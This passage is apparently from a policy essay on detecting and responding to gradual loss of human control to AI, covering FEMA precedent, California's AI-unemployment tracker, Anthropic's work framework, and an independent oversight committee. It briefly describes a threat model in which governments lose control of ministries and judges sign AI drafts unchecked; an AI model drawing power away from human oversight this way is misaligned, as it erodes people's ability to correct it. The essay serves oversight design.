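Existing emergency powers may not cover a decline without a start date. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Turning the Heat Up On Disaster Policy*, FEMA, the US disaster agency, has by precedent required disasters to be discrete and limited in time. This makes it hard to declare a disaster for extreme heat, which lasts whole seasons and causes deaths that medical records undercount. A loss of influence that took 20 years would fit the precedent even less well.

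One of the closest official schemes to such an alarm from 2026 is California's tracker of AI-related unemployment. *California launches early-warning system to track AI-driven layoffs* (Stephens, 2026) reported its launch in June. The state built it with the California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research centre at the University of California (California Labor and Workforce Development Agency, *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker*, 2026). Every month, the tracker analyses unemployment claims in occupations exposed to AI, so that the state can see early where workers need help. The lab publishes its tabulated data, so researchers outside the government can check the findings. A tracker like this becomes an alarm only if somebody is obliged to act when it reaches a particular reading.

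Anthropic has proposed something closer to a trigger, although a company's proposal does not bind governments. Digital Applied (2026), a business website, describes Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) as having three tiers tied to levels of unemployment. Statisticians already measure unemployment every month, but it measures lost work, and the framework treats sharing the gains from AI widely as the central challenge. In the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, sharing the gains restores household incomes while citizens keep losing leverage over the government. Tiers tied to unemployment would also miss judges who keep their jobs but sign whatever the AI drafts.

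AI companies shouldn't decide whether to sound the alarm, because they earn money from the delegation it might stop. The government has a conflict of interest too, since an investigation might find that it had lost control of its own ministries. The country could instead do as the famine analysts do, and have inspectors collect the evidence and a small, separate committee judge it. Parliament, the courts and the universities could each appoint some of the committee's members for fixed terms, and its budget could be agreed years in advance. The committee would need legal power to demand records from ministries and their AI suppliers. Its members would also have to be able to reach a finding without using the AI systems they were judging.

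The committee's independence would achieve little if the government could ignore its warnings. Parliament could make the response automatic, but the Sahm rule's false alarm in 2024 shows the danger of tying expensive measures to an indicator. As a compromise, a warning could automatically trigger only the cheap steps, an inspection and the training of reserve staff, while parliament would have to vote within three months on whether to ban new delegation. Politicians could still reject the committee's advice, but they would have to do so publicly and by that deadline.
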